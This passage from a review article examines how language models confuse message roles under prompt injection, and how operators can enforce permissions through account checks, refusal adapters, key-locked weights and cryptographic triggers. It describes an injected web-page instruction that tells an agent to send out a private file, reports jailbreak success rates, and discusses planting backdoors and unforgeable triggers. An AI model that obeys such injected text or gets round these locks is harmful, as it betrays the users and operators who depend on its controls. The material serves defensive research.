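A model can appear to respect the ranking just by refusing more requests, which would be a threshold shift. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. Without those examples, the model's average score for following the ranking rose slightly to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

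### Judging the sender by style

One explanation for the remaining failures is that models judge a message's source partly by how it sounds. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by training classifiers to identify a role from a model's activations. The training data placed identical passages of web text inside each role's markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers.

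The researchers then marked the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the models relied on the markers, the classifiers should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, in all four open models tested, the classifiers gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% and never gave tool output more than 20%.

This confusion predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 tests, an AI agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to send a private file to an outsider. The instruction stayed the same, but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts that the classifiers rated least like a user's message and 70% of those they rated most like one.

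Style also directly affected whether attacks succeeded. In another set of attacks, the text imitated the way a model writes its own reasoning. Rewriting that text in a different style, without changing its argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

The later text appeared in the input, the less the classifiers recognised it as a system message, and inserting system markers made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings that long system prompts lose priority.

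Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks by remembering what those attacks look like, not by recognising who is speaking. That may be too strong. The classifiers look for one pattern per role, so a model could still record the true role in a way they miss. Guo's trained model also improved on kinds of attack that were not in its training, which memory of particular attacks would not easily explain. Ye and colleagues examined the activations of only four models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, so the larger commercial models that did best in McCauley's tests may distinguish roles more clearly.

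### Why a role is weaker than a permission check

The operator's server can enforce part of the ranking exactly. It assigns each message a role, and it can prevent users from writing a genuine system message by removing special markers from anything they submit. If the server doesn't remove the markers, the model cannot detect a forgery. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) explains that the model converts a forged marker and a real one into the same numbers.

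Once the labelled messages reach the model, whether it follows the ranking depends on what it has learned. A permission check compares an account with a list, and the program doesn't carry out the request if the account lacks permission. A language model reads messages from every role as one sequence of tokens. A user's message can affect the computation of everything after it, including the reply, and training only makes it likely that the higher role will prevail. Repeated attempts helped attackers against GPT-5-Mini, though they wouldn't help against a correctly written permission check.

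Controlling who writes the system prompt isn't enough to give the operator a control channel that no one else can use. If a developer trains a model to respond to a trigger and keeps the trigger in a hidden system prompt, as Li and colleagues assume in *Backdoor4Good*, the same words may still work in a user's message. To prevent this, the developer would also have to train the model to ignore the trigger in user messages.

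The hierarchy is even less suited to images that change refusals without conveying an instruction. The blank image in Zhang and colleagues' experiment contained no instruction to rank, yet it moved the refusal threshold in most of their settings.

### Marking the source of each token

Ordinary role markers appear at the start and end of a message, and the model has to work out which role applies to the words in between. Some researchers have instead attached the role to every token. Models represent each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list, which the model learns for each role:

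input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

Each word enters the model as numbers that depend on its role, which can be system, user, data or output. The same word therefore has different numbers in a system message and on a web page. The software supplies the role separately from the text, so nobody can change it by typing. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds another learned set of numbers for each role, which later parts of the model use to determine how the messages relate to one another.

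*ASIDE* (2025) gives every token two embeddings, one for when it appears in instructions and one for when it appears in data. The model can then read a token's role from its embedding, which should make the role easy to track in later layers.

These designs make a role label much harder to forge, but a model still has to learn to act on it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* argues that a secure label must pass through every layer of the model unchanged, and presents ASIDE as an early example. That seems generous, because ASIDE sets the label at the input and relies on the later layers to preserve it, but nothing in the design stops those layers from mixing instructions with data.

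It is also unclear how well models built this way would withstand attacks that defeat ordinary role markers. Ye and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both cite such designs, but neither group tested one. Ye and colleagues still list clean separation of roles inside a model as an open problem. They suggest that their classifiers could show whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognise more attacks. Marking trusted text within the prompt did little to stop Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks.

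In practice, the software also has to label which tokens are instructions before the model reads them. That is easy when a program fetches a web page, but a user may paste an email into a chat and ask for a summary in the same message. The server can identify the user as the sender of the whole message, but it has no marker showing where the request ends and the email begins. ASIDE leaves it to others to work out how to find that boundary during a conversation. If the server marks the whole message as instructions, a command hidden in the email gets the user's authority.

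## Keys and permissions held outside the prompt

A server can identify the sender of a request and choose a safety setting from the account's record before the model processes the request. The model doesn't have to determine whether the sender is entitled to that setting, and users can't change it through the prompt because it isn't in the text. Researchers have also tried putting the control in the model's weights, and cryptographers have shown how to build a trigger that only one party can produce.

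### Permissions tied to an account

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran programmes that relaxed some safeguards for people who defend computer systems. Defenders often need help with work that looks like an attack, such as analysing malware or checking that a flaw can be exploited, and ordinary safeguards tend to block it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary" for verified users.

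OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same prompts at different levels of model access. When a user asked for working code to demonstrate a published software flaw, the default version refused and the version for verified defenders wrote it. When the user asked to run the code against a live internet address, the defenders' version refused too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool to do this and tried it on a local test system. Since the prompts were the same, the different answers came from the level of access.

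Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the filters that interrupt security work. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers. Applicants describe their organisation and their work, and for the highest tier Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic still blocks prohibited uses for all participants, and OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from stealing login details or deploying malware.

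If the server checks accounts correctly, an outsider can't switch on the looser setting by sending text or an image. The third premise, that the system cannot tell the operator's input from an outsider's, is then false for the setting itself. The operator can also take back a permission, whereas replacing a key that a model learned in training means retraining the model. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw any grant.

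An outsider who steals an approved account still gets its permission, so both companies have tightened their logins. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI has since 1 September 2026 required individual members of its programme to have a passkey held on a hardware device. Members without one can keep using ChatGPT, but only with the stricter standard access. Anthropic has given members of its Defense tier until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, the strings that programs send to identify an account. Until then, each key expires after seven days. Like a password in a prompt, an API key works for anyone who copies it.

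### False accounts and borrowed permission

Some outsiders can open an account under a false identity instead of stealing one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect the replies as training data for their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

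The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods or sent requests in identical patterns. An operator that checks each applicant separately could miss these links.

These accounts are evidence that people can evade identity checks on a large scale, but most of them probably faced much lighter checks than a trusted-access applicant does. Anthropic doesn't report that any of them obtained looser cybersecurity safeguards. But it lists security research programmes, educational accounts and startups as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and says it has strengthened verification for all three.

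An honest member can also pass its permission on to others. If an approved company built a product that sent its customers' prompts to the model, those customers would get the company's looser setting without being checked themselves. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for work done for customers. It accepts applications for services in which the applicant's own staff use the model and customers receive only finished work, such as a report. As of October, it was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves.

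Even without such a product, strangers' text reaches the model through approved accounts. A malware analyst gives the model files that attackers wrote, and some malware contains text aimed at AI tools. The attackers can't change the account's setting, but their text reaches a model whose safeguards are already looser. The server has checked the analyst's identity, but the model still has to distinguish the analyst's instructions from those in the file.

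The account also provides little information about the target. An approved tester may have permission to attack one company's servers but not another's, and an internet address in a prompt doesn't show whether the tester has permission to attack the server there. OpenAI says wider access will require more confidence about who users are, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

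### Refusal modules added for each customer

OpenAI's programme can give a verified user a different version of the model, but an operator with many combinations of permissions would need many versions. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes keeping one model and adding small modules to it after the account check. It is intended for chatbot companies that charge separately for features such as mathematics or writing database queries.

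For each feature they train an adapter, a small set of numbers that the server adds to the model's weights. With the mathematics adapter attached, the model answers a mathematics question by saying that the user is not authorised. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for all the features they have not paid for:

weights for this customer = original weights + sum of the adapters

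Attaching an adapter takes about a second, and each is less than 2% of the size of the model.

Each adapter strengthens refusal, so simply adding them made the model refuse too much. With several attached, it could reply "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt, including those about features the customer had bought. He et al. fixed this by measuring how strongly the combined adapters can change the activations in each layer and scaling them down if they exceed a limit. The limit is a fraction of the strongest single adapter's strength, and 0.8 worked well on one model. The models then refused every locked feature and scored at most 7 percentage points lower on the others.

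To make the refusals harder to bypass, the researchers attacked the model during training. For each example, they searched for the small change to the activations that would do most to bring back the forbidden answer. They then trained the adapter to refuse despite that change.

They tested the result with four published jailbreak methods. In the strongest setting, the attacker has a copy of the locked model and uses its replies to improve the prompts. The table gives the attacks' lowest and highest success rates against Locket and against a password lock that He and colleagues trained themselves, across nine combinations of model and locked feature.

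| Attack | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot (a long prompt full of example answers) | 12–92% | 0–2% |
| GCG (a string optimised by computer) | 25–87% | 1–3% |
| TAP (another model rewrites the request) | 55–94% | 2–3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (another model develops strategies) | 68–97% | 3–5% |

The large difference probably comes more from the training than from where the permission is held, since the password lock had no comparable training against attacks. He et al. mention another password-locked model, with extra protection, that resisted adversarial prompts, though its other abilities got somewhat worse.

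The attacks on the locked model were also general-purpose methods, and none was designed around the adapters. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied only after adapting their attacks to each one. The Locket paper says that stronger attacks may evade its method. Its tests counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and the locked features were ordinary skills, so the results don't show how well an adapter would hold back dangerous information.

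Locket guarantees that a customer can't detach an adapter from the server's model by sending a prompt. This doesn't cover anyone who holds the weights, because they can run the model without the adapters. He et al. say the design also prevents customers from sharing credentials, since it has no secret password. But customers still log in somehow, and two people can share a login unless the provider prevents it.

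A software fault can also unlock features in Locket. The original model has every feature unlocked and the adapters lock them, so if the server fails to attach an adapter, the customer gets the feature it should have locked. An operator using adapters for safety would do better to have the server refuse the session when an adapter is missing.

### A key that rearranges the weights

None of this helps a developer that publishes its model's weights, because no server stands between the user and the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Tiered Language Model for that case. Everyone downloads the same file, but people with a secret key can rearrange some of the weights to give the model abilities that the published arrangement lacks.

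The key is a list of swaps. One entry might swap a neuron in the third layer with a neuron in the ninth, along with the weights that connect each neuron to the rest of its layer. Other entries swap attention heads. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. For the larger of the two models, the key is about 13 kilobytes.

Swapping parts of an ordinary trained model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. In the first stage, both learn from the same public text. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, which pushes the public arrangement to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage, the developer freezes that 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, lowering a combined loss:

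total loss = loss on private data with the key + β × change in public behaviour without the key

The number β sets how strongly training protects the public version. Training both arrangements adds about 5% to the computation if every twentieth step includes the keyed one.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights, tiny by current standards. Teaching the keyed version of the larger model Spanish did not improve the public version's Spanish. After they trained the larger model to follow instructions, its keyed version won over 85% of comparisons on a standard test, while its public version won about 15%. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled all 400 with the key and none without it.

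The researchers then attacked the lock on the biographies in three ways. First, they simulated an attacker who had half of the biographies by fine-tuning the public version on that half. The model learned that half perfectly but recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Models not previously trained on the biographies did the same. If the public version could easily access the hidden facts, training on some of them might have brought out the rest, as it did with password-locked skills in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments.

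Invented biographies are easy to protect from this attack because one person's salary can't be inferred from another's. Skills are harder to protect. The instruction-following data came from Alpaca, a public dataset, so anyone could presumably fine-tune the public version of the model on it and get a similar ability without the key. The researchers did not report whether a locked model regains a hidden skill faster than a new model would learn it, which is the more important test for something like knowledge of virology.

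In the second attack, they applied randomly chosen parts of the correct key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. An attacker who tries swaps one at a time and checks for the private facts would therefore get almost no signal. But the keyed arrangement also learned ordinary English, so how well the model predicts English text might be a better sign that a key is partly correct, and an attacker could measure that without any private data. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches for the key among the attacks they didn't try.

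The third attack used a simple detector to find the movable weights by their size. Its F1 score was 54%, where 100% would mean finding all of them with no false alarms. This narrows the search, but the attacker still has to work out which parts change places.

So far, the design has resisted these three attacks in experiments where the attacker has the whole file, but El Feghali and colleagues say they have no cryptographic proof. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities because models this small don't have the real ones. A leak would be harder to repair than on a server, because the developer can't change the key in copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who gets the key can use it on all of them.

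Unlike triggers and passwords in the prompt, this key can't be applied by any prompt or picture. People with the weights can remove refusals without a key, so the key makes most sense for controlling access to knowledge that the public version actually lacks.

### A trigger that nobody else can forge

An operator who wants a proof has to turn to cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes, as a warning, a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank can't find the backdoor by testing. Customers can't make new changes themselves, which is the property an operator wants in a control channel.

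The construction uses a digital signature, which has two keys. The signing key is secret, and its holder uses it to compute a signature for a message. The verification key can be public, and anyone can use it to check that a signature matches a message, but not to make one. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input to the model as a message w, an instruction y and a possible signature σ. In the loan example, the signature could sit in the last digits of the amount requested. The altered model works like this:

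output = what y asks for, if σ is a valid signature of w and y

output = the original model's output, otherwise

They prove that someone can add such a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure, provided that strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist. In such a scheme, an attacker who has seen signatures on many messages of their own choosing still can't produce a new valid signature, except with negligible probability. These schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography assumes that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that the attacker has limited computing power, that the input has room for a signature, and that the signing key stays secret.

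Under these conditions, seeing a working trigger doesn't help an outsider make another. Unlike a leaked password, which works on every later request, a signature is valid only for the message it was made for. An outsider could still copy a whole signed input and send it again, which the theorem doesn't count as a forgery. An operator could guard against this by including a date and a customer's name in the signed message and having the software check them.

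The protection against forgery holds even against someone with the weights, because they contain only the verification key. But that person can edit their own copy, replacing the verification key with one whose signing key they know, as one step in the proof does. On an open-weight model, the signature therefore prevents forgery of the operator's trigger but doesn't keep the behaviour behind it locked.

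The same paper has a second construction that hides the backdoor from people who inspect the weights of certain simple models. Its key is a fixed pattern added to the input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the pattern can recover it by subtraction and reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model can be both impossible to copy and invisible in the weights, but an operator protecting its own switch only needs it to be impossible to copy.

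### Why fine-tuning can't produce such a trigger

The operators in earlier examples trained models to respond to a trigger phrase by showing them examples with and without it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method can't give a trigger the protection of a signature. If training on labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, someone else with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule. The operator can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, because the operator's own training would also fail.

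Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a simple secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one position was large enough. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and a defender's models, trained on the same amount of data, did so 85% to 93% of the time. Under a harder rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

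The proof assumes the other party has a representative set of triggered inputs. Someone who has never seen a secret string may still be unable to find it, so the result doesn't make long random keys useless. But it means an operator who wants a signature check has to build it some other way. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

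A hosted service can more easily use ordinary software to check the signature before the model runs and then select the setting, much as it would after checking an account. This protects against forgery without changing the model.

### Exclusive use of a switch and exclusive influence over refusals

The altered loan model gives the original model's output whenever the signature is missing or invalid. Any weakness in the original model is therefore still there. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which compares two attackers. One has seen signed inputs, and the other has seen none:

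chance of success with signed examples − chance of success without them ≤ a negligible amount

An attacker succeeds here by finding any small change to an input that flips the model's decision, with or without a signature. The theorem guarantees only that signed examples don't help the attacker do this. An attacker who could already succeed 90% of the time by other means may still succeed 90% of the time. The researchers say that a stronger definition, under which attackers could find no new harmful input, might be impossible to satisfy. Only the operator could flip decisions if the original model had no such weaknesses, but no one has shown that of a language model.

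Suppose the operator of a public assistant sets its refusal setting to strict and requires a valid signature to change it. A user then attaches a blank white picture to a harmful request, which made some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested refuse less. The model may answer even though the setting is still strict and the user has forged no signature. Similarly, an account check stops an ordinary user from selecting the permissive version, but it has no effect on a jailbreak that works on the default version.

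Verifying users protects an ability less if the default model already has it. OpenAI describes the first GPT-5.5-Cyber as trained mainly to be more permissive, without much more skill at cybersecurity than GPT-5.5, so a good enough jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would give an unverified user much of what the verification protects. A company can instead keep a more capable model away from the public. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Jailbreaking the Claude models that were public at the time could not give an outsider abilities that only Mythos Preview had.

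An operator can have exclusive use of a switch if its server checks accounts properly and the account holders are who they say they are, or if its signature scheme is sound and the signing key stays secret. Even then, outsiders can influence what the model refuses by sending it other inputs.
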